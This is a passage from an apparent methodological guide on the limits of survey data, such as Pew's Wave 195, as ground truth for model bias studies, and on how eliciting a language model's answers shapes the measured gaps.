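| Answer Wave 195 | 86% | 31 |

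Multiplying the four rates gives a cumulative response rate of 3 per cent. The 86 per cent rate applies only to people who had already agreed to answer surveys regularly and had kept doing so.

Some kinds of people are more likely than others to stay in a survey panel. According to Pew Research Center's *Why and how we’re weighting surveys for past presidential vote*, Democrats with a college degree tend to remain active, so Pew retires them at a higher rate. Pew also pays more to members of groups that seldom respond.

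Weighting handles the remaining imbalances. Each member starts with a base weight that reflects their chance of recruitment, so a person who was twice as likely to be picked counts half as much. Pew then adjusts for how it selected members for each wave. In Wave 195, it invited every Asian American on the panel to get more precise results for that group, then weighted their answers down to match the group's share of the population.

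Pew then calibrates the weights, adjusting them until the sample matches the population on a list of traits. The usual method is raking, in which the pollster adjusts the weights to match one trait at a time. Matching the second trait slightly disturbs the first, so the pollster repeats the process until the sample matches on every trait. For Wave 195, the targets for age, sex, education, race and region came from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, and the target for volunteering came from another government survey. Many targets combine traits, such as education within each age group, because a sample can have the right number of graduates and the right number of young people but too few young people without degrees.

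Calibration can give a few people very large weights. If a wave has only a handful of respondents from a hard-to-reach group, one person's unusual answer could noticeably change the result for that group. Pew therefore trims the weights at the 1st and 99th percentiles, which makes the estimates steadier but means the weighted sample matches its targets slightly less closely.

### The party balance is an input

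Pew has also weighted the panel to party affiliation since 2014 and, since June 2025, to turnout and candidate choice in the 2024 presidential election. Wave 195 contains no independent evidence about how many Americans are Republicans, because Pew supplied that number when it calculated the weights.

The vote shares come from official results, but as Pew Research Center notes, no government survey measures partisanship. Pew therefore takes the party shares from its own National Public Opinion Reference Survey, a yearly survey that people can answer online, on paper or by telephone. Pew Research Center's *2026 National Public Opinion Reference Survey Methodology* (2026) reports that Pew sent letters to 19,860 households, with two dollar bills visible through each envelope, and received 5,511 completed interviews, with a response rate of 30 per cent. That is ten times the cumulative response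 rate of Wave 195. The party target is still a survey estimate, with a margin of error of 1.8 points, and the survey it comes from is itself weighted to the 2024 vote.

It also goes out of date. Wave 195 used the 2025 edition, and the country moved about 4 points toward the Democrats over the following year, according to *Democrats' edge in midterms polling depends on how pollsters weight by party* (Morris, 2026). A 4-point change in the margin between the parties means roughly 2 per cent of adults switched from the Republican to the Democratic column. On a question where 90 per cent of Democrats and 40 per cent of Republicans agree, that switch raises national agreement by 1 point. The reference distribution in Wave 195 may be up to a point too conservative on such questions, which would make a left-leaning model look slightly further from the public than it is.

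Morris, who publishes a monthly poll, measured how much these choices matter by reweighting the same interviews. The published Democratic lead for Congress was 7.1 points. It rose to 7.9 when he updated the party target to 2026, to 8.7 when he counted independents who lean toward a party as members of that party, and to 9.2 when he treated the leaners as separate groups. Weighting to the 2024 vote limited these shifts. Without that target, the first change would have raised the lead to 10.0.

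Party weights directly affect the result of a partisan bias study that measures a model's distance from the whole public. They hardly matter when the study measures the model's distance from Democrats and from Republicans separately, as Törnberg and Schimmel did, because changing the number of Republicans in a sample doesn't change how Republicans answered.

That second comparison depends on whether the Republicans in the panel resemble other Republicans, and weighting to party cannot correct the problem if they don't. Trussler's *Advanced Topics in Weighting* gives an example in which a sample has too few short people, and those it has are unusually athletic. Weighting to height gives those few people more influence and makes the estimate of athleticism worse. Something similar could happen if Republicans who join a panel trust institutions more than those who decline. The Republican reference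 distribution would then probably be too close to the Democratic one, and a left-leaning model would look closer to Republicans than it is.

Pollsters disagree about political weighting, but *Weighting Polls on Party Affiliation and Past Vote* (Keeter and Kennedy, 2026) cites evidence that it has made polls modestly more accurate. Almost 70 per cent of national polls used it in 2024. In *FAQs about political weighting in polling and its limitations* (2026), the two Pew researchers concede that there are good arguments against it, many of which Pew used to make itself. Pew changed its position because response rates fell steeply and one party's supporters became more reluctant to take part.

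One objection, made by Nuttycombe, Foley and Kersting in *Total Recall Bias*, is that some people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 and have since soured on him now say they didn't vote for him. A pollster who weights to the 2024 result then gives extra weight to those who still admit it, who are more loyal to him. Nuttycombe and colleagues estimate that this makes polls understate support for Democrats by 1 or 2 points. Pew's panel largely avoids the problem because Pew asked most members about their vote straight after the election and checked official records to see whether they had voted. But the yearly survey used to set the party targets relies on people's memories, so it may introduce a little of the error.

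Pew tested how the new vote target affected its results in April and June 2025. Of 184 estimates, 182 changed by 1 point or less, and most of those that changed moved toward Republican positions. Approval of suspending asylum applications, for example, rose from 38 to 39 per cent. OpinionQA's waves date from before this change. If they had the same slight excess of Democratic voters that Pew found in 2025, comparing a model with them understates its leftward lean by about a point, which matters for a gap of 2 points but is trivial for a gap of 20.

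### Errors that the margin of error leaves out

The published margin of error covers only the random error from drawing a sample. Other errors would remain even if Pew interviewed a hundred times as many people in the same way.

The address list covers an estimated 90 to 98 per cent of the population, and Pew's surveys also leave out people in institutions such as prisons and anyone who speaks neither English nor Spanish. If the list missed 5 per cent of adults, and 40 per cent of them supported a policy that 60 per cent of other adults supported, the survey would put support at 60 per cent when the true figure was 59. People without a settled address probably also write little of the online text from which models learn. To the extent that the survey and the training text miss the same people, the measured gap between the model and the survey will be smaller than the gap between the model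 and the whole population.

Nonresponse can cause larger errors. Pew Research Center (2021) found that, before weighting, Republicans and people who lean Republican made up 45 per cent of new panel members in 2015, 40 per cent in 2018 and 38 per cent in 2020. Refusal by Republicans may explain the fall, but so may the change from telephone to postal recruitment or a real shift in party loyalties. In Morris's reanalysis of the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 people, Trump had 43.2 per cent of the two-party vote in 2024 when the sample was weighted by demographic traits alone. His actual share was 50.7 per cent. Compared with that sample, a model with left-leaning answers would look much closer to the public than it is.

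Wording effects can be larger still. Pew's guide *Writing Survey Questions* describes a poll from January 2003 in which 68 per cent of Americans favoured military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule. When the question added that American forces might suffer thousands of casualties, 43 per cent favoured it. Neither percentage is the public's "real" support for the war, so a researcher who shortens a question for a model and keeps the old percentages may mistake the effect of the new wording for bias in the model.

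Earlier questions in a survey can also affect the answers. In another of the guide's examples, from December 2008, 88 per cent of people said they were dissatisfied with the state of the country if they had just been asked about President George W. Bush, compared with 78 per cent if they had not. Most tests give the model each question alone, so a model that matched the 78 per cent exactly would appear to understate dissatisfaction by 10 points if the reference survey had asked about Bush first.

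People also answer an interviewer differently from a web form. The Pew report *From Telephone to the Web* describes a 2014 experiment that randomly assigned panel members to answer by telephone or online. On the telephone, 62 per cent said they were very satisfied with their family life, compared with 44 per cent online. A model's answers would therefore look gloomier when compared with a telephone survey than with an online one. Wave 195 is almost entirely online, with 3,362 web interviews and 126 by telephone.

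Social desirability probably explains that difference, and it affects online answers too, though less. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) analyses a survey from November 2024 in which 84 per cent of registered voters claimed to have voted that month. Official voting records give a better estimate of about 77 per cent. Part of the excess may come from politically engaged people signing up for surveys, but people are also known to say they voted when they didn't. A model that gave the true turnout would be scored as about 7 points too low. On questions about prejudice, the error favours the model if respondents hide intolerant views, because a model trained never to express such views then looks closer to the public than it is.

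Finally, belonging to a panel may change people. By October 2020, members who had joined Pew's panel in 2014 had taken 58 surveys on average. Amaya, Hatley and Lau (2021), in *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research*, report an experiment in which Pew asked 1,000 randomly chosen members nothing about news and media for 11 months, while inviting 10,855 others to six surveys on the subject. Afterwards, 57 per cent of the first group and 50 per cent of the second said they followed government and current affairs most of the time.

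The researchers think that experienced members exaggerate their interest in the news less, since there is no obvious reason why surveys about news would reduce that interest. They found no sign that membership changed how people voted or their party identification in general, although newly recruited women were less likely than established members to identify with a major party. Conditioning is therefore a minor worry for most political questions. But a model that answered like a first-time respondent would appear to overstate interest in the news by several points.

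### How far surveys miss when the truth is known

Pollsters find out how wrong they were mainly from elections. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild, Goel and Gelman, 2018) compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of campaigns with the results of 608 state-level American elections. The typical error was about 3.5 percentage points, roughly twice what the polls' stated margins implied. Polls of the same election also tended to miss in the same direction, by about 2 points on average, so averaging them doesn't remove this shared error.

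The American midterms of November 2026 followed this pattern. *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, 2026) compared final polling averages with unofficial vote counts in 27 races for senator and governor. Democrats beat their averages by at least 2 points in 23 of them, and the average difference was about 4 points (*Early 2026 election analysis finds polls understated Democratic margins*, 2026). In the national House vote, Democrats were on course to win by about 13 points, while the final polling average had them ahead by 8.9 (Rothschild, 2026, *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016*).

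These figures are errors in the margin between two candidates. If a poll puts a race at 50 to 46 and the result is 52 to 44, the margin is wrong by 4 points, but each candidate's share is wrong by only 2. Model studies usually compare shares, so the relevant error in 2026 was about 2 points, about the same as the shared error in the earlier elections.

Individual pollsters varied more. *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) ranked five of them by their final polls in six close Senate races. The average error in the margin ranged from 2.10 points for the New York Times and Siena to 7.15 for Emerson, though some of that difference must be luck, since each pollster covered only four to six races.

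The 2026 polling error went in a new direction. Polls had underestimated Trump in 2016, 2020 and 2024, and many pollsters adjusted their weights in response. Rothschild suggests that these adjustments may have caused the 2026 error, since weighting to the 2024 vote assumes that Trump's voters will turn out again, but the cause is still unsettled. A survey of all adults is less vulnerable to this mistake, because people who voted in 2024 and stayed home in 2026 still belong to its population. But researchers can't correct a survey by assuming that its error runs in the same direction as last time.

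Election misses are debatable evidence about the accuracy of opinion surveys. Dimock (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*, argues that surveys are well suited to measuring attitudes, and that the hard part of election polling is predicting who will vote. A survey of all adults doesn't need that prediction. However, pollsters discover their election errors when the votes are counted and try to fix them, and they have no such check on opinion questions.

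Vaccination records offer a check on surveys that doesn't involve turnout. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with official counts of American adults who had received a first dose of a Covid-19 vaccine. By May 2021, a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey, with about 75,000 responses every two weeks, overestimated it by 14 points. An online panel from Axios and Ipsos with about 1,000 responses a week gave reliable estimates.

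The two large surveys had very small margins of error, but their estimates were wrong. If a researcher had used the Facebook survey as ground truth, a model that gave the correct vaccination rate would have appeared to be off by 17 points, and that gap would have been highly significant in any test based on the survey's sample size.

### Opt-in panels and bogus respondents

Opt-in panels are a cheap way to collect many new human answers to compare with a model's, but they were less accurate than probability panels in Pew's 2023 benchmark study, *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*. Pew asked members of three panels of each type about matters for which good official figures exist. The average error was 5.8 points for the opt-in samples and 2.6 for the probability panels.

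Much of the difference comes from bogus respondents, people who click through surveys for the reward without trying to answer truthfully. They tend to answer "yes" whatever the question. Mercer recounts that in the 2023 study, 8 per cent of the opt-in respondents answered yes to at least 10 of 16 yes-or-no questions, many of them about uncommon things, compared with between 1 and 2 per cent in the probability panels.

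Mercer's own study used 11,114 opt-in interviews from November 2024 and included four questions to which the true answer is virtually always no. Six per cent of respondents said they used Fizzypress, a social network that doesn't exist. Nine per cent said they had received payments from a railway agency that closed in 1920, 8 per cent that they had served on a rare type of icebreaker, and 10 per cent that they had visited the International Space Station. Eighteen per cent answered yes to at least one of the four. If this survey were used as ground truth, a model that estimated that no Americans had visited the space station would be counted as 10 points off.

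The same thing happens, less visibly, with conspiracy theories and support for political violence. If 1 per cent of genuine respondents hold some extreme belief and a tenth of the sample says yes to everything, the survey will show about 11 per cent. A model that correctly puts the figure at 1 per cent will then appear to underestimate the public's extremism.

Bogus respondents also tend to pick whichever option comes first. Mercer's survey asked whether undocumented immigrants should be allowed to stay in the country legally, and 43 per cent chose "not allowed" when it was listed first, compared with 34 per cent when it was listed last. The average effect across 13 questions was 7 percentage points for all adults, 11 for people under 30 and 12 for Hispanic adults. Showing the options in random order stops this tendency from favouring one side, but the bogus answers still flatten the distribution,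 so a model that spreads its answers evenly scores better than it should.

Errors are largest for young and Hispanic adults because bogus respondents often claim to belong to those groups, perhaps to qualify for more surveys. In the 2023 study, errors for both groups were nearly twice as large as for the whole population. This is a problem for research on language models, much of which is about whose views a model represents badly. With opt-in data, a large gap between a model's answers and those of Hispanic adults may be partly due to respondents who only pretended to be Hispanic.

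Fake respondents are hard to remove. Mercer compared three methods by the share of remaining respondents who said yes to at least 10 of 15 questions. Before screening, the share was 7 per cent. Dropping everyone who failed a trap question cut that share to 1 per cent. A commercial screening service cut it to 2 per cent, but rejected nearly half the sample. Keeping only people whose names and addresses matched a voter file raised it to 12 per cent, because many honest people declined to give their details.

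The survey's voting figures show how errors can cancel out. Before any screening, Trump and Kamala Harris were tied at 48 per cent, close to the true result of about 50 to 48. Screening out bogus respondents gave Harris a lead of 3 to 7 points, depending on the method. The genuine respondents leaned too far toward Harris, and the bogus ones had offset this because most claimed to have voted for the winner. An accurate election figure is therefore weak evidence that a sample's other answers are sound.

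Some opt-in respondents now use chatbots to answer surveys. Mercer judged that 1 per cent of the written answers probably came from AI, and subtler ones may have gone undetected. For most surveys this is ordinary fraud, but a researcher who compares a model with such data is partly comparing it with other models, so the measured gap between the model and human respondents is too small.

Opt-in surveys can still be useful. Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling's future?* accepts that opt-in and probability panels may give similar results for a simple question about all adults, such as approval of the president, and that badly weighted probability polls have been far off in recent elections. Dimock adds that some opt-in pollsters have decent records, although their methods are often too opaque for outsiders to know why. An opt-in sample is a reasonable rough check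 on a model's overall lean on a mainstream issue, but a poor choice for studying small groups or rare beliefs.

### Whether a 3 per cent response rate is disqualifying

A survey that loses 97 per cent of the people it approaches may seem unfit to be ground truth for anything. The usual reply is that bias depends on how respondents differ from everybody else, as well as on how many there are. If *r* is the response rate, and the three averages are those of respondents (*R*), nonrespondents (*N*) and the whole population, then

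$$\bar{y}_R - \bar{y} = (1 - r)\,(\bar{y}_R - \bar{y}_N)$$

Suppose 62 per cent of respondents and 60 per cent of nonrespondents support a policy. At a response rate of 3 per cent, the survey overstates support by 0.97 × 2, or 1.9 points. If the response rate is 30 per cent but the two groups differ by 10 points, the error is 0.70 × 10, or 7 points. Weighting reduces this error by shrinking the difference between respondents and nonrespondents.

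By the same formula, a 10-point difference between respondents and nonrespondents produces an error of only 1 point if 90 per cent of people respond, but 9.7 points if 3 per cent do. A survey with a response rate that low therefore depends on its weights to make respondents resemble everyone else.

There is decent evidence that good weights can correct an unbalanced sample on political questions. Adding the true 2024 vote to Pew's weights barely changed its estimates, which suggests that the earlier adjustments had not left the panel badly unbalanced. In Morris's reanalysis of the Cooperative Election Study, adding party affiliation, including leaners, to the weights raised Trump's share from 43.2 to 49.9 per cent, within a point of the actual result. The same change worked less well on the 2020 survey, where it raised his share from 41.9 to about 45.4 per cent, compared with an actual 47.7.

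Weighting is less effective at correcting errors in attitudes that have little connection to the variables it uses. Wave 195 asked about AI chatbots, and Pew weights its sample to match how often the public uses the internet, but has no target for how people feel about new technology. If people who agree to answer surveys online are also more at ease with chatbots, the wave will overstate the public's comfort with AI. On a question like that, a difference of a few points between a model and the survey doesn't show which is further from public opinion.

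### What to check in the methodology statement

Most of these problems are visible before a researcher puts a single question to a model. A survey's methodology statement and questionnaire should answer the following:

- **How did people get into the sample?** A pollster can weight an opt-in sample to census figures and call it nationally representative. Random selection from a list of addresses or telephone numbers is a different thing.
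- **What is the cumulative response rate?** For a panel, the rate for one wave leaves out everyone who refused to join or later dropped out.
- **Which traits did the pollster weight to, and from what year are the targets?** A study shouldn't treat any of those traits as a finding of the survey. A political study needs a sample with some political target, ideally based on votes that respondents reported soon after the election.
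- **Who could not take part?** The languages, the provision for people without internet access and the exclusion of institutions all belong here.
- **How many people are in each group that the study will compare?** Wave 195 has 1,513 Republicans and Republican leaners, which is plenty. A group of 80 is not, whatever the size of the whole survey.
- **What exactly did respondents see?** The researcher needs the full wording, the questions that came before, the order of the options and whether everyone got the same version.
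- **How did the pollster look for careless or fake answers?** Pew removed two people from Wave 195 for patterns such as always choosing the first option. An opt-in survey needs much stronger checks, and the statement should give the number of people they removed.

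## Getting answers from the model that can be compared

Researchers need a method for collecting a model's answers, just as pollsters need one for collecting people's, and the measured gap between the two sets of answers depends on the method they choose. In Libovický's tests, changing only how the software picked each word of the reply changed how close one model's answers were to Americans'. With one setting, they were about as close as those of other Western publics, and with another they were further away than Iranians' answers.

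### Three ways to obtain a model distribution

Santurkar and colleagues read the probabilities of the answer letters directly. This takes one query per question, but not every company releases the probabilities, and some release only the highest ones. According to *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI returns probabilities for only the top 20 tokens, so an unlikely option may not have one.

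Researchers can instead ask the question many times and count the replies. If each reply is a single letter drawn according to the token probabilities, the counts will approach those probabilities. If the model reasons before it answers, the counts can differ widely from the probabilities read without reasoning, because each line of reasoning may lead to a different answer. The counts also depend on the temperature, a setting that controls how often the software picks a less likely token. At a temperature of zero, known as greedy decoding, it always picks the most likely token. Repeating the question then gives essentially the same reply each time, so counting the replies doesn't reveal a distribution.

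A model can also state the percentages itself, for example by writing that 25 per cent of people would choose A and 45 per cent would choose C.

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) compared these methods in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, but changed one by having the model write 30 sample answers in a single reply. They first told the model the probability that a biased coin would land heads, so that it knew the right distribution, and asked it to simulate a flip. The token probabilities for "H" and "T" were far from the stated odds, while the percentages and the 30-flip sequences were much closer.

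They then had models answer political, cultural and literary questions as members of various groups. The table gives the average total variation distance between the models' answers and the groups' real answers, so lower is better.

| Model | Stated percentages | 30 answers in one reply | Answer-token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
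| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Spreading the answers evenly over the options would score 0.363. All three models scored better than that when they stated percentages, but none did when Meister and colleagues used token probabilities. GPT-4's problem was mostly overconfidence, since flattening its token probabilities improved its score from 0.550 to 0.273. The method in the middle column is also at a disadvantage, because even 30 draws from the correct distribution would differ from it by 0.115 on average.

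Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) argue in *Speak vs. Know* that a model's stated percentages measure its knowledge of a group's opinions, while its token probabilities measure its behaviour. When they had three open models answer World Values Survey questions as people from particular countries, the most likely answer differed between the two methods on 37 per cent of the questions. A model could therefore score well on its stated percentages but, when asked directly, choose a different answer from the one it had given the highest percentage.

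The advantage of stated percentages lay in how widely they spread the answers. Liu and colleagues measured this with normalised entropy. For a question with *k* options and shares *p*, it is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log p_i$$

which is 0 when all the answers fall on one option and 1 when they are evenly spread. A 90/10 split on a two-option question has an entropy of 0.47. Without steering, human answers averaged 0.77, stated percentages between 0.83 and 0.87, and token probabilities between 0.17 and 0.51. In picking a country's most common answer, or one near it on the scale, the two methods were about equally accurate.

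The choice between them depends on the claim. Stated percentages suit the claim that a model is wrong about what Republicans think, because they are the model's estimate of those opinions. They are a poor measure of its default answers. Even when Liu and colleagues named no group, they told the model to give percentages "based on your understanding of how humans may respond". A model that estimates a 50/50 split in public opinion on abortion may still take one side whenever a user asks about it. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* also uses stated percentages, so its scores are better read as measures of the model's knowledge than of the values a user would encounter.

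Liu and colleagues suggest mixing the two distributions. Across six models, the mixture agreed with the model's most likely direct answer 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 71.6 per cent for stated percentages, but its distance from human answers was larger, at 33.8 per cent compared with 28.8 per cent. That may be a good trade-off for a simulation, but the mixture is less useful for diagnosing bias, because a gap between it and human answers could come from what the model has learned or from how it answers.

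### Answers that depend on the letter

The strongest evidence against using token probabilities comes from *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023). The study tested 43 models, ranging from 110 million parameters to GPT-4, on 25 questions from the American Community Survey. The US Census Bureau uses this survey to collect facts about people, such as their sex, education and health insurance. The human answers came from about 3.2 million records, so sampling error was negligible.

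Americans split almost evenly on the question about sex, while nearly everyone answers "no" when asked about giving birth in the past year. The models' answers didn't reflect this difference. Each base model's answers had similar entropy on all the questions. Larger models tended to spread their answers more than smaller ones.

The researchers suspected that the models were responding to the letters. They tested this by asking each question with the options in every possible order, or in a sample of orders when there were too many, and averaging the probability each model gave each letter. They defined "A-bias" as the average probability of "A" minus the probability expected by chance (1/*k* for a question with *k* options). All the models had a substantial A-bias, and it was strongest in those with a few billion parameters or fewer. Further training on instructions or human ratings did not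 remove it. Human respondents also favour options near the top of a list, but the models still preferred "A" when that letter appeared lower down.

Suppose a model gives "A" a probability of 80 per cent regardless of what the option says. If "male" is option A, the model appears to represent a population that is 80 per cent male. Reversing the options makes the population appear 80 per cent female, and averaging the two orders gives 50/50.

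When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged the base models' answers over the different orders of the options, the normalised entropy was close to 1 on every question, whatever the model's size. This means the answers were split almost evenly, and the content of the options had almost no effect on them. Models with further training varied more from question to question, but their answers were still more evenly spread than the census answers and generally no closer to them than the base models' answers were. GPT-4 came closest to the human data, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

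### Why even answers seem to represent somebody

A model that spreads its answers evenly will still be closer to some groups than to others. In the table's invented example, two groups answer two yes-or-no questions. Group 1 is divided on both, and Group 2 is nearly unanimous. The last two columns show the average gap, in percentage points, between each group and two models. The first model says yes half the time, and the second says yes 65 per cent of the time on the first question and 35 per cent on the second.

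| Group | Yes to question 1 | Yes to question 2 | Gap from the 50/50 model | Gap from the 65/35 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 45% | 55% | 5 | 20 |
| Group 2 | 90% | 10% | 40 | 25 |
| Group 2 with its opinions reversed | 10% | 90% | 40 | 55 |

The comparison doesn't show which opinions the 50/50 model favours. The model seems to represent Group 1 very well, but its gap from Group 2 would be the same if everyone in Group 2 held the opposite opinions. The problem is worse with the 65/35 model, which takes Group 2's side on both questions but still comes out closer to Group 1.

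Comparing each score with that of an even split, which is 5 points from Group 1 and 40 from Group 2, corrects this. The 65/35 model is 15 points further from Group 1 than an even split is, and 15 points closer to Group 2, so the comparison correctly shows that the model takes Group 2's side.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in real surveys. The more evenly a group's answers were spread, the better the models appeared to represent it. Because census questions are about facts rather than opinions, they repeated the analysis on the Pew questions from OpinionQA and on about 2,300 questions from international surveys. The pattern held there too, particularly after they shuffled the options. In the OpinionQA data, people on low incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics had the most evenly spread answers among groups defined by the same trait. Santurkar and colleagues had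 found these same groups closest to the base models. People over 65 and the widowed, whom all nine models had represented poorly, had the least evenly spread answers.

A preference for certain letters is a convincing explanation of the base models' results. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the shift toward liberals in OpenAI's feedback-trained models could also be an artefact. That suggestion is harder to extend to newer models, because the ones Törnberg and Schimmel tested moved toward Republican answers when the asker claimed to be a conservative, and a letter preference would not produce that shift.

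### Whether newer models have the same problem

Models no longer typically give near-uniform answers when researchers ask them directly. Liu and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and found that the average entropy of the token probabilities was 0.32, compared with 0.75 for people. Low entropy doesn't rule out order effects, since a model that always picks "A" has low entropy even though its answer changes when the options are shuffled.

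Ahnert and colleagues tested for order effects in ten open models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families. They generated 32 million answers with eight methods, mostly simulating how individual Americans and Germans had voted. Each question appeared with its options in the original or reverse order, and with or without index letters. They measured agreement between the versions with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the largest models, with 32 to 70 billion parameters, kappa was 0.27 when they took answers from the probabilities of the first token. It was 0.74 when the software made the model write out one of the valid options, and 0.76 when the model answered freely and then classified its own answer.

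Much of the instability therefore comes from reading the answer off the first token. The remaining instability may be larger for default answers, which a model gives without a description of a person, because these models had detailed descriptions to work from. Ahnert and colleagues also caution that their results on simulating people may not apply to testing a model's own leanings.

The uniform-answer problem has reappeared in the percentages models state, which are now more evenly spread than human answers (0.85 on average in Liu and colleagues' six models). By this method, Mongolia ranked second among 66 countries and regions for similarity to OLMo-3.1-32B, a model with almost no Mongolian text in its training data. This is probably because Mongolians' answers were also close to evenly spread.

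| Country | Alignment with OLMo-3.1-32B | Alignment with an even split | Share of the remaining distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.892 | 0.800 | 46% |
| Mongolia | 0.888 | 0.863 | 18% |
| Myanmar | 0.767 | 0.750 | 7% |

The last column divides the model's improvement over an even split by the largest improvement possible. The United States and Mongolia are almost tied on the usual score, but by this measure the model matches Americans much better than Mongolians.

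### Sampling, reasoning and the links between answers

Libovický's experiment shows how much depends on the choice between greedy decoding and sampling. He put 143 World Values Survey questions to each of his four models, with and without an instruction to reason before answering. For Mistral, the mean squared difference from Americans' average answers, on a 0-to-1 scale, was:

| | Greedy decoding | Sampling |
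|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.094 | 0.041 |
| Step-by-step reasoning first | 0.188 | 0.022 |

The same measure ranged from 0.009 between the United States and Britain to 0.069 between Germany and Iran. Reasoning brought Mistral closer to Americans with sampling but took it much further away with greedy decoding.

Suppose a model answers a 1-to-10 question with 9 in 60 per cent of its replies and 2 in the other 40 per cent, while the public's average is 6. Greedy decoding may produce only the 9, which gives a squared difference of 0.11 when the scale is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The sampled replies average 6.2, so their squared difference from the public's average is almost zero, although every reply is at least 3 points away from it.

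Even when a model's average answers match the survey's, its answers may not be correlated with one another the way people's are. In a survey, people who want religion to play a larger role in society are more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický calculated the correlation between every pair of questions, across respondents for the survey and across repeated conversations for the model, and then measured the distance between the two tables of correlations. The distance ranged from 0.64 to 0.95 between human populations, but was 1.62 for Mistral with reasoning and sampling, the setup whose averages were closest to Americans'. Mistral's answers were also much more strongly correlated overall than people's. In the same setup, LLaMA 3's correlations were about as strong as people's, but they linked the wrong questions, and its distance was still 1.29.

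Steering doesn't solve this. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compared a model prompted to answer as various groups with one fine-tuned on Reddit posts by members of those groups. The fine-tuned model was better at matching the share of people who chose each answer. The prompted model was slightly better at matching the correlations between questions, but neither model matched them well. A study that compares models with people only one question at a time cannot detect this failure, which matters if the study claims that a model holds a group's worldview.

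Libovický recommends reasoning, dozens of samples and several measures, but Ahnert and colleagues found no consistent benefit from reasoning. This disagreement matters less for a test of bias than it seems, because both judge a method largely by how close it brings the model's answers to human answers. A researcher who picks the method with the smallest gap between the two has partly decided the result in advance. It is better to pick the method that most resembles how people will use the model. For most chatbots, that means sampling replies, with reasoning turned on if users get it.

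### Prompts and updates

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) found similar problems with GPT-3.5 Turbo. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, they gave the model descriptions of 7,530 respondents from the American National Election Study and had it rate social groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), 30 times for each person. Its ratings were close to the human ones on average but varied too little. Simulated Democrats and Republicans were also more hostile to the other side than real ones.

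The lack of variation has practical consequences. Bisbee and colleagues calculated how many people a study would need for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a rise in partisan hostility since 2012. The answer was 172 using the real survey data and 21 using the simulated data. When they used each dataset to estimate how traits such as age and party relate to the ratings, 48 per cent of the estimates differed significantly between the two, and about a third of those pointed in opposite directions.

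They also ran the same prompt in April and July 2023, before and after OpenAI updated the model. On average, a rating of 0 in April became about 19 in July, and a rating of 100 became about 94. A researcher comparing the two runs might have mistaken the effect of a software change for a rise in tolerance among Americans.

Newer models' answers still change with the prompt and the date it is run. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash predict the answers of 340 General Social Survey respondents to two questions about vaccines. Four per cent of the respondents disagreed that vaccines are safe, compared with 34 per cent in Claude's predictions and zero in GPT-5.4-mini's. Describing income as a bracket instead of a dollar amount moved GPT-5.4-mini's answers further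 from the survey and Claude's closer to it. Repeating the original prompt one or two months later also shifted the two models' results in opposite directions, but the researchers could not tell whether model updates or random variation caused the shifts.

Their main finding is that a prompt can improve predictions about individuals while making the overall distribution worse. Suppose five people out of ten support a policy. With one prompt, the model correctly identifies three supporters and three opponents. It gets six people right, and because its mistakes cancel out, it predicts the correct 50 per cent support. With a second prompt, it correctly identifies all five supporters and three opponents, so it gets eight people right but predicts 70 per cent support.

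On a question about confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety, a formal prompt that listed each person's details raised Claude's agreement with individual answers but moved its distribution of answers further from the survey's. The effect was small and unusual. Of the 17 clear changes in distribution across all the models and prompts, 15 were improvements. Still, it means researchers can't choose a prompt for its accuracy about individuals and assume that the distribution will also be more accurate.

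### Multiple choice and free text

People rarely ask a chatbot to reply with a letter, so multiple-choice results should be compared with the model's written answers. *My Answer is C* (2024) made this comparison for models trained to follow instructions and found that first-token probabilities badly misrepresented the written answers. The first token of a reply is often not an answer. For example, a model might have a 95 per cent probability of opening with a refusal, 4 per cent of answering "A" and 1 per cent of answering "B". Rescaling the probabilities of the two letters to total 100 per cent would then give an 80/20 preference for A, even though the model almost always declines to answer.

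*Look at the Text* (2024) also found that written answers change less than first-token answers when researchers alter the prompt, except in Mistral, the one model tested whose first token usually matched its text. These models are older, but Ahnert and colleagues found a large difference between the two methods in 2025, which suggests that the advice still holds.

The multiple-choice format can skew a model's answers even if the researcher reads the whole reply. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) mentions acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever statement is offered, and therefore tests models with open questions as well as agree-or-disagree scales. If most of the statements in a questionnaire are conservative, a model with this tendency will look conservative.

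Free-text replies have to be converted into survey answers. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) let models answer European values questions in any form and used fixed rules to place the replies on the survey's scale. In a hand check of 127 replies that were not a single number, the rules had classified 97.6 per cent correctly. However, most of the 127 were refusals or invalid answers, which may be easier to classify than nuanced opinions. Some models also gave inconsistent answers when asked again, most notably DeepSeek's and Mistral Medium 3.5 at higher reasoning settings.

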